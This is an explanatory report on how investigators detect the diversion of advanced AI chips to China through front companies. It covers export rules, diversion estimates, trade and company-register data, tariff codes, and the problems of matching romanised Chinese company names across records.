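# Entity Resolution Errors and Front Companies in Detecting AI Chip Diversion

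## How AI chips are diverted and what record linkage is asked to find

AI chip diversion is the delivery of advanced AI chips to a user or country other than the one the seller declared or the law allows. Most of the concern is about China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, began restricting sales of these chips to Chinese buyers in October 2022. Chinese buyers have continued to get them, largely through companies elsewhere in Asia that order the chips in their own names. Officials, exporters, researchers and journalists try to find those companies by comparing customs declarations, company registers and ownership filings. These records seldom share an identifying number, and one company can appear in them under several spellings. Deciding which records refer to the same company is called record linkage or entity resolution,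 or "matching" for short.

### Which chips, and which buyers

The diverted chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many calculations at once and that data centres use to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its export limits by performance, not by brand. The first limits date from 7 October 2022, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Tighter limits a year later ended legal sales to China of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had been able to sell there under the original limits.

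Export rules have since loosened for some chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency reviews applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips are no stronger than about the level of Nvidia's H200. It still presumes that it will refuse anything stronger, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party adds that Chinese firms can lawfully buy the L20 and L2, two Nvidia models just under the threshold. An H200 in a Shanghai data centre may therefore be there under licence, so finding one does not by itself show diversion.

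Selling restricted chips to a buyer outside China still requires a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated this in guidance issued in May. The January rule treats such a subsidiary more strictly than its parent. A Chinese company can have its H200 application considered on its merits at home, while its Singapore subsidiary faces a presumption of refusal.

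Until 19 November 2026, location alone did not trigger a licence requirement for a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent on paper. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the newest rule, lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-based companies. BIS justified them by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nearly everything investigators have learned about diversion so far comes from the years before this change, when a local name and address were enough to avoid a location-based licence requirement.

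### From chip maker to real user

A barred buyer in China thus has little to gain from applying for a licence or ordering openly. It needs somebody else's name on the order, but only until the chips cross the border, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

An ordinary chip sale leaves plenty of room for a front company. Nvidia typically sells its chips to partners such as Supermicro, which build them into servers, commonly with eight GPUs each. The server maker sells to a data-centre operator or AI laboratory, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Somewhere along the way, the paperwork names an end user, the company that will supposedly run the machines. Each seller knows its own customer but may know very little about that customer's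 customers.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security), recounts a 2024 order reported by the technology news site The Information. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. To hide the buyer's nationality, the broker helped it set up a Malaysian company with a website and an email address. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, so the broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre, where the servers stayed long enough for an inspector to see them. Some weeks later the servers went to China. Other sellers told reporters that they labelled shipments as tea or toys.

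BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. Exporters do most of the checking, working mainly from documents that the buyer supplies.

### Fronts, shells and ordinary traders

A front company buys or trades on behalf of a party that it conceals. A shell company has little or no business, staff or assets of its own. Reports of smuggling often use the terms interchangeably, and the Malaysian company in the H100 order was both, but a company can be one without being the other. Many shells hold a patent or a flat for an owner who makes no secret of it, and a front can be a working business. Grunewald and Fist think the largest diversions would run through real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, which have customers and machines, plausibly need more machines, and could send part of each order to China.

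US investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, diverted AI chips to China. Epoch AI cites press figures that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs and that Nvidia staff could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. Whatever investigators find, a search for companies with no staff and no premises would have missed Megaspeed.

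An ordinary trading company causes the opposite problem because it can look like a front. It may have three employees and a rented room, and its normal business is to buy goods it will never use and ship them across borders soon after they arrive. It differs from a front only in that it does not hide its customer, and customs records have no field that shows this.

### Three questions that a link can answer

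Investigators can mean quite different things when they say they have "linked" two companies. In an invented example, the importer Bukit Lampu Systems is registered in Malaysia, and BIS has put the Chinese firm Qiulan Computing, of Hangzhou, on its Entity List, the list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence.

A customs declaration names the importer as "BUKIT LAMPU SYSTEM S/B", and the Malaysian register lists "Bukit Lampu Systems Sdn Bhd". An analyst can in principle tell whether these are the same company if both records include enough detail besides the name, ideally a registration number, otherwise an address or telephone number. C4ADS, a non-profit group in Washington that investigates illicit networks, did this kind of work for a New York Times investigation. Its analysts went through more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and found several buyers that were also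 on the Entity List.

*Does one own the other?* Suppose that a holding company in Hong Kong owns all the shares in Bukit Lampu, and Qiulan owns all the shares in that holding company. The names have nothing in common, so comparing spellings would not connect them, and customs records would not help. Company registers and ownership filings can show the link, but only as far up the chain as they disclose shareholders. C4ADS (2026) tried this with Megaspeed and reported a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Such filings often can't establish much more than that.

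One company can buy chips for another without any ownership link between them. Now suppose that Bukit Lampu belongs to an accountant in Penang and Qiulan holds no share in it, but Qiulan sends the money and receives the servers six weeks later. The ownership records are accurate, but they don't connect the two companies. The evidence is in bank transfers, contracts, messages and the movement of the goods, most of which only a court or an enforcement agency can obtain. In one American prosecution, the House committee notes, payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from the stated end users. Analysts outside government can often buy trade records, which may supply a hint. C4ADS found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Such records can establish that goods moved on, but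 not on whose instructions.

Common ownership does not make a company a front, and a front may have no owner in common with the party it serves. A subsidiary that openly declares its Chinese parent, for example, is not a front, though it still needs a licence. Matching software mostly deals with whether two records name the same company, and conclusions about ownership and fronts depend on that answer. If the "Bukit Lampu" in the customs data is a different firm, the investigator has traced the wrong company's shareholders and cargo.

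### False links and missed links

A false link joins two records that belong to different companies, or shows a relationship that does not exist. A missed link occurs when the matching fails to join two records that belong to the same company, or to find a real relationship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program compares 1,000 pairs of records and a careful clerk then establishes the truth about every pair.

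| | Really the same company | Really different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Program joined the pair | 72 | 18 (false links) |
| Program did not join the pair | 28 (missed links) | 882 |

Precision is the share of asserted links that are true. The program asserted 90 links and 72 were true, so its precision is 72/90, or 80 per cent. Recall is the share of true links that the program found, here 72 out of 100, or 72 per cent. The share of correct decisions is much higher, at 954 in 1,000, but it is not very informative because a program that never linked any records would have got 900 right.

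Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. A program that accepts looser matches will find some of the 28 missed pairs but add to the 18 false ones. Precision is also easier to measure. An analyst can estimate it by checking a sample of the links the program made. Estimating recall requires knowing about the links it did not make, and that knowledge is mostly missing for front companies, which are set up to avoid detection. The same gap explains why estimates of the whole trade have such wide ranges.

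### How many chips

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Because they had no count to start from, they described two routes, gave each uncertain quantity a range, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from those ranges many times. On the first route, small resellers buy through overseas shell companies. Grunewald and Fist assumed that China has between 38 and 150 such sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. They based these ranges on press interviews and their own search of Chinese shopping sites. The ranges are so loose that the low ends give under 8,000 chips a year and the high ends give 1.8 million.

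In the other route, one to ten real cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting at least 40 per cent of them. Grunewald and Fist estimated only a 20 per cent chance that this happened in 2024, always alongside the small resellers, and assigned about 5 per cent to the possibility that their whole framework was wrong.

Even their count of sellers involves a matching problem. They concede that some sellers may run several online shopfronts and that some shopfronts may have nothing to sell.

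Epoch AI's estimate, published ten months later, is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were diverted through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100. Epoch AI took a weighted average of two estimates to produce this range. The first started with public allegations of diverted or missing exports, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it for diversions that nobody has noticed, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second looked at sales in China and used the CNAS method of multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, with some changes, such as an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer whom journalists could find. Its median was about 700,000.

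Epoch AI's corrections on the export side correspond to precision and recall. It assumed that about 80 per cent of alleged diversion really happened (precision) and that about 25 per cent of all diversion has come to light (recall). The 25 per cent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because Epoch AI had no closer comparison, and its range is 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote says 10 to 60). For illustration, if 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million.

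The Megaspeed case and the US prosecution of Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion worth of servers account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. The indictment identifies the intermediary only as "Company-1". Epoch AI judged from reports about Megaspeed's suppliers that Megaspeed and Company-1 appear to be different companies. If it had judged them to be the same company, it would have had to check how many chips it was counting twice. This one judgment therefore affects how up to 111,000 H100-equivalents are counted.

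The medians of 140,000 and 660,000 differ more than the underlying estimates do, because the first counts chips in a single year and the second measures computing capacity over two. When Epoch AI compared the estimates in chips for 2024 alone, its figure was 169,000 and CNAS's was 136,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since Epoch AI took part of its model from CNAS.

Customs totals provide a more independent check. An item in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs services can disagree for innocent reasons, for example when one records where goods were made and the other where they went next, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling. The totals contain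 no company names. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced in trade records, through three countries and over three years, were worth about $13.4 million, less than half of one per cent of that gap.

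## The trade, company-register and ownership records, and what they leave out

To identify the buyers behind a gap in customs totals, an analyst needs records of individual shipments, then the registration and ownership records of the companies named in them. A company's registration number is the best detail for linking these records because it stays the same when the company changes its name or address. Most trade records available outside government omit this number for the foreign buyer.

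### US export declarations

An exporter sending goods out of the United States generally has to file a declaration, either itself or through an agent. eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, lists the fields. The American exporter must enter its Employer Identification Number, a tax number, and may not use another company's. For the foreign recipient, it enters a name and address but no identifying number.

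On the form, that recipient is the "ultimate consignee", but it need not be the company that will use the goods. If the buyer is a reseller and the exporter doesn't know whom it will sell to, the exporter lists the reseller. A Malaysian trading company can therefore correctly appear as the ultimate consignee of servers that it will pass on within weeks. In a "routed" export, the foreign buyer arranges the shipping through an agent in the United States, and eCFR's *Party Responsibilities for Data Elements in Routed Export Transactions* makes that agent responsible for the consignee field. So a front company that arranges its own freight can choose the agent who describes it to the government.

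The form has a related-party box, which applies if the exporter or the consignee owns at least 10 per cent of the other. The box identifies an American firm selling to its own subsidiary, but not a consignee whose Chinese parent has no stake in the seller. The export control classification number would identify restricted chips (3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090) better than any other field on the form, but only if the exporter fills it in honestly.

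The declarations are confidential. Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2008) listed detecting exports to unauthorised users as one purpose of the declarations, and BIS and other federal agencies can search them for that. The rules in eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* do not let journalists, researchers or foreign governments do the same. An exporter can get back only what it filed itself, so a server maker cannot see from the declarations that its new customer has placed the same order with three competitors.

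Large parts of the trade are missing from this file because American licensing rules cover many chips made and sold abroad, but only goods leaving the United States need a declaration. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling by US Customs and Border Protection, describes a Blackwell rack whose computing trays come from Taiwan and go to Mexico for assembly. If the same trays had gone from Taiwan to Malaysia, there would be no American declaration.

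A sale inside the United States needs no export declaration either. In a Texas smuggling case that The Wire China followed, Alan Hao Hsu's Houston company, Hao Global, bought Nvidia chips from the server maker Lenovo as a domestic customer and named a false American end user. Hsu has pleaded guilty. Investigators say others in the ring sent chips to Canada labeled as "adapters". Exporters generally need no declaration for goods that need no license and whose final destination is Canada, so a box labeled this way and addressed to Canada may leave no entry in the system.

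### Trade records on sale

Analysts outside government buy their trade data from vendors such as Panjiva and ImportGenius, which resell two kinds of record. A manifest is a carrier's list of its cargo. It gives the shipper, recipient, description of the goods, number of packages and weight, but normally no price. A customs declaration, which the importer or exporter files, adds the tariff code, quantity and value.

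American ocean manifests can be public, although a shipper may ask customs to withhold its name and address (eCFR). Air cargo has no equivalent public record, and much of this trade goes by air. Hao Global's first consignment was flown from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Malaysian customs seized 72 AI servers at an airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

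Trade-record coverage depends on what each country publishes or lets leak. Vendors have detailed declarations for India and Vietnam, but little shipment-level data for Singapore or Hong Kong. Even the detailed sources may not last, since India made it an offence in 2022 to publish traders' customs details without legal authority. These gaps affect what investigators find. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but Singapore's absence from that list does not show that fewer chips pass through it.

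Names in trade records are often unreliable. A record may name a freight company instead of the buyer, or the bill of lading may read "to order", which lets whoever holds the document claim the goods. Clerks also abbreviate and misspell names. Names matter less in Vietnam, where an importer's tax number is also its company registration number, so an analyst whose vendor supplies that number can look up the importer directly in the company register.

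### Why a tariff code doesn't find a GPU server

Analysts searching trade records for AI servers rather than a particular company usually start from the tariff code. Nearly all countries share the first six digits and add their own after that. US codes have ten digits, but none is specific to GPU servers.

CBP classified that Blackwell rack, which contains 72 GPUs, under 8471.50.0150, a code for computer processing units. Three days later, it gave an ordinary Dell database server the same code in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). The server has room for GPUs, but its code is the same with or without them. Later that month, CBP also used the code for a set of gaming PCs in *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026).

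Chips shipped outside a complete machine fall under other codes. CBP's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) classified an AI accelerator in a rack-mounted chassis as computer parts, 8473.30.5100, and its *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) did the same for a plug-in graphics unit. The first six digits of that code cover most computer parts and accessories, according to UNCTAD's *ICT goods categories and composition (HS 2022)* (2025). Bare GPU chips have their own line in the American schedule, 8542.31.0040, which Wove's *Graphics processing units (GPUs)* reproduces. Other countries don't have to use the same last four digits, and the six-digit code, 8542.31, also covers processors and controllers of every sort. One GPU may therefore cross one border under 8542.31 as a chip, the next under 8473.30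 on a board, and a third under 8471.50 inside a server.

Researchers disagree about which customs codes to use. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses 8542.31 for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers, which would leave out the Blackwell rack as CBP classified it. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, built a language-model tool to sort the ten-digit US codes and concluded that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. A method like Waugh's is suited to estimating totals but cannot identify individual shipments of AI equipment, because a code can be mostly AI equipment by value and still include thousands of gaming PCs.

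American customs ran into the same problem when President Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on certain AI chips in January 2026. Three tariff codes weren't enough to define the goods, so the proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), added technical limits in an annex. CBP's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* gives importers the details. One of the two sets of limits covers chips with a total processing performance (a measure of computing speed) between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, a range that includes Nvidia's H200. Importers now file an extra code for chips inside the limits, so American import entries separate some AI chips from other goods. Blackwell chips are too fast for either set of limits,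 so the entries still group them with ordinary computers.

Value and weight narrow down what a shipment could contain, but they don't identify it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a record shows $2.5 million of goods under 8471.50 weighing 1,300 kilograms. The shipment could be ten GPU servers at $250,000 and 130 kilograms each, or 50 well-equipped database servers at $50,000 and 26 kilograms each. The number of units would distinguish the two, but some records give the number of pallets or cartons instead. When the unit count is accurate, the price per unit can help identify the goods. Hao Global agreed to pay $10.8 million for 60 boards of H100 chips, or $180,000 a board, and few other circuit boards cost that much. The recorded weight may also be an estimate, because American rules let exporters estimate the weight of each item in a mixed container.

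Searching trade records by product assumes that the declarant told the truth. The servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026 were shipped as "computer components", and another consignment, worth $12.2 million, as "electric components", according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). American prosecutors allege that workers in the Texas case covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand "SANDKYAN" and that the export papers called the goods generic computer parts, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. A search for "Nvidia", "H100" or 8471.50 would return none of these shipments if the code matched the false description. It would return traders who described their goods accurately, many of them lawful, so a product search misses the largest share of shipments where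 the deception is greatest.

A shipment record that misdescribes the goods still names the importer. Investigators who already suspect a company can look up all its shipments, however they are labeled, and ask why a new firm with no warehouse is importing millions of dollars' worth of adapters. To identify such a company in the first place, they need the company registers.

### Company registers

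BIS guidance from May 2025 shows which company-register details matter. WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls, counts eleven behavioural warning signs in the guidance. They include customers who ordered advanced chips only after October 2022 and customers who order commercial quantities to a residential address. A register can supply a company's founding date and address, and it is the usual source of a stable identification number.

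**Mainland China** has the best company identifier. Every company has an 18-character Unified Social Credit Code. The first character identifies the registering authority, the second the type of organisation, and the next six the place of registration. The next nine repeat an older organisation code, which helps match documents from before the system began in 2015. The last is a check character. Each character has a value from 0 to 30, and the first 17 values are multiplied by fixed weights (powers of 3 modulo 31) and added together. The check character's value brings the total to a multiple of 31. Because 31 is prime, changing any one character means the total is no longer a multiple of 31, so a program can reject a code with one mistyped character without looking it up.

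The mainland register lists a company's Chinese name, legal representative, capital, address, line of business and history of changes. For ordinary limited companies, it also lists the shareholders. In their annual reports, companies add a telephone number and an email address, which are useful for matching, though nobody checks most of them.

Foreign analysts have poor access to Chinese company records. Anyone in China can search the government's free website, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, but it often fails to load abroad. Most foreign analysts used commercial copies, mainly Qichacha and Tianyancha, until those services began to block or restrict overseas users in 2022 and 2023. Since then, analysts have relied on resellers, saved copies, or people in China. China widened its counter-espionage law in July 2023, which makes it risky for people there to help.

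**Hong Kong** is far more open, which matters because so many mainland groups hold companies through it. *Hunter-Gatherer* (2026), a briefing by Datenna, a firm that sells Chinese company data, counts 26 companies with a direct Hong Kong parent among 96 backed by China's national chip fund. Until 27 December 2023, each Hong Kong company had two numbers, one from the Companies Registry and one from the tax authority. The registry then adopted the tax authority's eight-digit business registration number as the single identifier, so older contracts and filings may carry a number that no longer appears on new ones. Private companies list their shareholders in a yearly return, so a sale of shares the day after one return may not show up until the next.

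Since October 2022 the registry has withheld directors' home addresses and part of their identity-card or passport numbers from the public. Officials, banks and lawyers can apply for the full details, but journalists cannot. This makes it harder to trace the owner of Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company that was the buyer in Hao Global's second deal. Its owner on paper is named Wang Lei, one of the most common names in China. An analyst with the full identity number could check whether this Wang Lei also owns other companies, but one who has only the name and part of the number may well link two different people.

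Company filings can also mislead. The Wire China found that someone had set up Fortune Global's website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a Shenzhen company, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called Fortune Global a Shengda subsidiary in a regulatory filing. Shengda doesn't appear in the Hong Kong register. Either the supplier was wrong or Wang Lei holds the shares for somebody else, and an analyst can't determine which from the register.

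**Singapore and Malaysia** both let anyone buy company profiles, which list directors and shareholders. A Singapore company has a ten-character Unique Entity Number that starts with its year of registration. It uses the same number on its customs declarations, so Singapore officials can match a shipment to a company without comparing names. Outsiders can see the register but not the declarations. Since June 2025 the public can also see whether a Singapore director or shareholder is a nominee, someone acting for another person, but not whom they act for. Malaysia switched to 12-digit company numbers in October 2019, so older companies have two numbers, and many of their documents show both.

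The United States has no national company register. Each state keeps its own and numbers its companies separately, so the same number may belong to one firm in Delaware and another in Texas. States rarely ask companies to name their shareholders. Delaware publishes little more about a limited liability company than its name, number, date of formation and registered agent, the local firm that accepts its legal mail. Thousands of unrelated companies share a big agent's address, and a matching program that treats a shared address as strong evidence will wrongly match them to each other.

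### Owners and parents

The shareholders listed in a company register are often other companies or nominees. Governments created beneficial-ownership registers to record the people who ultimately own or control a company. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia all now require companies to keep or file this information, but only officials and a few others, such as banks, can see it.

The United States began collecting filings for such a register in January 2024. It would have covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In March 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the register, exempted all companies formed in the United States, and it made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. About 20,000 foreign companies registered in the United States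 still have to file. The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A Texas company wholly owned by someone in Shenzhen files nothing, while a Hong Kong company that registers to do business in Texas must report its foreign owners. FinCEN will also delete the data it already holds on American companies and individuals.

The U.S. Treasury says in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change relieves small businesses without compromising national security. The change does remove a source of evidence in chip cases, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. The public never had access to the filings, so outside investigators are no worse off. Nor would a filing have exposed Hao Global, because Hsu owned the company himself and hid its customer. The register would have been most useful against an American company with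 a concealed foreign owner. Federal agents must now get that information in some slower way, such as through the company's bank. Banks must still ask about owners when they open an account, though FinCEN has to revise that rule too.

*Stopping Sensitive Technology Flows* (2025), by Sayari, a company that sells linked trade and ownership data, attributes the problem to records scattered across more than 250 jurisdictions and describes ownership information as increasingly accessible. The records are scattered, but the American retreat and a November 2022 ruling by the European Union's highest court suggest that access is shrinking. The ruling struck down general public access to member states' ownership registers. Better software can link scattered records only if the analyst is allowed to see them.

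Two worldwide identifiers would make it easier to join company records if more companies had them. The Legal Entity Identifier is a free-to-search, 20-character code used mainly by companies that trade in financial markets. Its record usually includes the company's local registration number and sometimes its parent, which makes it very useful for linking records across countries. But only about three million exist, and a small electronics trader has little reason to pay for one. Companies can also decline to name a parent, and their records become outdated when they stop paying the yearly fee. The other identifier, the D-U-N-S number, is issued by the data firm Dun & Bradstreet to a much wider range of businesses, including small ones. The firm charges for most of the associated data, and its records of corporate ownership rely partly on what companies report about themselves. Suppliers to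 the US government also have to declare their parents, which helps with large contractors but hardly helps with a trading company in Penang.

### Chinese public tenders

At the end of the supply chain, Chinese public bodies such as universities and hospitals publish invitations to tender and award notices. An award notice gives the buyer, the supplier, the price and often the model and quantity, so a single notice can name both the H100 and its Chinese user. C4ADS searched such documents, and Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on purchases by institutions under US restrictions.

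Procurement notices give the buyer's name in Chinese characters, so it usually matches the mainland register exactly, and some include the social credit code. However, private companies such as Alibaba need not publish their purchases, and military buyers may publish theirs on restricted sites or not at all. An award records an agreement to supply chips, which may never arrive. The notice also doesn't show how the winning dealer obtains the chips. The dealer is normally a mainland company at the end of the route, and the Malaysian or Singaporean companies earlier in the route appear only in trade records, under names in Latin letters.

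### Which records can be joined

The Entity List is the list investigators most want to check companies against. It has names, aliases and addresses but generally no registration numbers, and Reuters has found errors in its entries. Most of the other matches between datasets also depend on names.

| Records to join | Key they share | Who can do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export declaration and the exporter's tax records | Employer Identification Number | US officials | State registers seldom publish the number |
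| US export declaration and the carrier's records | Sea booking number or air waybill number | US officials | The waybill number is optional for air cargo |
| US export declaration and a foreign company register | Name and address | US officials | No number for the foreign company |
| Vietnamese customs record and Vietnamese register | Tax number | Anyone whose vendor supplies it | Covers importers in one country |
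| Other commercial trade records and a company register | Usually name and address | Anyone who pays | Freight companies in place of buyers; misspellings |
| Singapore customs declaration and Singapore register | Unique Entity Number | Singapore officials | Outsiders can't see the declaration |
| Hong Kong, Singapore or Malaysian register and mainland register | Name of a shareholder or director | Anyone with access to both | Common personal names; Latin letters against Chinese characters |
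| Chinese tender and mainland register | Chinese name, sometimes the social credit code | Mostly people in China | Restricted access from abroad |
| Legal Entity Identifier and a company register | Local registration number | Anyone who can search the register | Few small traders have an identifier |
| Entity List and any of the above | Name, alias or address | Anyone with the other record | Errors and omissions in the list |

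## Chinese company names in Latin letters

A mainland Chinese company has one registered name, which by law must be in standard Chinese characters. Investigators outside China usually see that name in Latin letters, in trade records, on invoices and on the Entity List. The mainland register has no official English version of the name, so the company, its shipping agent and its customer can each spell it differently without anyone making a mistake.

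### The four parts of a registered name

A Chinese company's full registered name normally consists of a place, a trade name, an industry and a legal form, in that order. Suppose Qiulan Computing, the invented Hangzhou firm on the Entity List, has the registered name 杭州秋岚计算科技有限公司. The first two characters, 杭州, are the city, Hangzhou. The next two, 秋岚, are the trade name, Qiulan, which means "autumn mist". After that, 计算科技 means "computing technology" and 有限公司 means "limited company".

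The trade name is the most distinctive part of a company's name because the founders choose it, while the other three parts come from short lists that all companies share. A huge number of companies, for example, are Hangzhou technology companies with limited liability. Trade names are not unique, though. A registration authority refuses a name it has already registered for a company in the same industry, but other companies can use the same two characters in a different industry or under a different authority. Ningbo Qiulan Computing and Hangzhou Qiulan Catering could both exist and be unrelated to each other or to the firm on the Entity List.

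Some companies leave the place out of their names because they operate in several provinces, and others put it in brackets near the end. In *A database linking Chinese patents to China's census firms*, He, Tong and colleagues (2018) give the example of a TCL-Legrand joint venture with "(Huizhou)" just before its legal form. When cleaning names for matching, they kept the words in brackets, because these often distinguish sister companies, and removed the legal form, which rarely does.

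### One company in many spellings

Trade records and invoices could show the invented company under any of these names.

| Form | How the name might appear |
|---|---|
| Registered name | 杭州秋岚计算科技有限公司 |
| Traditional characters, as in Hong Kong and Taiwan | 杭州秋嵐計算科技有限公司 |
| Pinyin, spaced by word | Hangzhou Qiulan Jisuan Keji Youxian Gongsi |
| Pinyin, spaced by syllable | Hang Zhou Qiu Lan Ji Suan Ke Ji You Xian Gong Si |
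| Pinyin without spaces | HANGZHOUQIULANJISUANKEJI |
| Pinyin trade name, the rest translated | Hangzhou Qiulan Computing Technology Co., Ltd. |
| Everything translated | Hangzhou Autumn Mist Computing Technology Co., Ltd. |
| English name of the company's own choosing | Aumist Technology |
| Acronym | HQCT |
| Cantonese-based spelling, Hong Kong | Hangzhou Chau Lam Computing Technology Company Limited |
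| Wade-Giles spelling, Taiwan | Hangchou Chiu Lan Computing Technology Co., Ltd. |

Pinyin is mainland China's official system for writing Mandarin in Latin letters. Hong Kong spellings usually follow Cantonese pronunciation, in which the same two characters sound like "Chau Lam". Taiwan has used several systems, and many names there still follow the older Wade-Giles system, which would spell the trade name Ch'iu-lan. *A Multi-View Approach Based on Naming Behavioral Modeling* (2020), a study that matched Chinese users' accounts across social networks, had to allow for all three and for Tongyong Pinyin. Tongyong Pinyin was Taiwan's official system for some years and would produce "Cioulan".

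People usually drop the apostrophe in Ch'iu, and the resulting "Chiu" can also stand for any character that pinyin spells "jiu". Two of the twelve traditional characters in the table's second row have different computer codes from their simplified forms. The variation looks minor to a Chinese reader, but an exact-match program will not connect the two rows until somebody converts one script to the other.

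The name in the Hong Kong row could also belong to a different company. A clerk at a Hong Kong freight company might well write the Hangzhou company's name that way, but a company registered in Hong Kong as Chau Lam Computing Technology Limited would be a separate legal entity, even if Qiulan owned all its shares.

English names that companies choose for themselves cause the worst missed links. A company can put "Aumist" on its website and invoices without anyone's approval, use "Qiulan Technology" on its next order, and change both names a year later. A program that compares spelling would rate "Aumist" and "Qiulan" as unrelated, but would rate "Qiulan" and "Qiuhan" as nearly identical, even though Qiuhan could be a different firm. Companies may change names this way without intending to deceive, but a company that wants to hide can do the same.

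The English and Chinese names of American Chinese restaurants can also differ, for innocent reasons. *Lost in Translation* (2026) started with 3,172 of these restaurants and paid Chinese speakers to read the Chinese names off photographs, because the map data had only the English ones. The researchers found both names for 1,722 restaurants and studied the systematic discrepancies between them, but found only an English name for the other 1,450. A restaurant advertises to two sets of customers, which an electronics trader may not need to do. But both choose their English names independently of their Chinese ones, so the Chinese name has to be found separately.

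### Many companies in one spelling

Pinyin causes the opposite error when people leave out the tone marks, as nearly everyone does in business documents. Without the marks, Mandarin has only about 400 syllables. China's standard list has 8,105 characters, so each syllable stands for about twenty characters on average, and two syllables could in principle stand for about 400 different pairs of characters.

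Many of those pairs would make absurd names, so a fairer count includes only characters that a founder might choose. For "qiu" these could be 秋 (autumn), 丘 (hill), 邱 (a surname), 求 (seek), 球 (globe) and 裘 (another surname). For "lan" they could be 兰 (orchid), 蓝 (blue), 岚 (mist), 澜 (wave), 览 (view), 揽 (gather), 缆 (cable) and 斓 (many-coloured), but founders are unlikely to pick 懒 (lazy) or 烂 (rotten). These six and eight characters make 48 possible trade names, all written "Qiulan" in pinyin. A stricter count, with four characters for "qiu" and five for "lan", would still give 20.

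The ambiguity of pinyin matters less when a record keeps the rest of the company's name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 companies in China have a trade name spelled "Qiulan" in pinyin, that 2 per cent of them are in Hangzhou, and that 10 per cent describe themselves as technology or computing firms. If place and industry are unrelated, the full name "Hangzhou Qiulan Technology Co Ltd" fits 600 × 0.02 × 0.10, or about one company. A shipping record that lists only "Qiulan Technology Co Ltd" fits 60. Shippers prefer short names, so records with this little information are common.

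A program can turn 秋岚 into "Qiulan" with little uncertainty, but nobody can tell from "Qiulan" alone which of the 48 names it came from.

### Directors' names

Investigators often connect companies through a shared director or shareholder, but people share names even more often than companies do. About 2,000 Han Chinese surnames are in use, and the 100 most common cover about 87 per cent of the population, according to counts cited in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Wang and Li each belong to roughly 100 million people. Given names have only one or two characters, and there are no middle names to help tell people apart.

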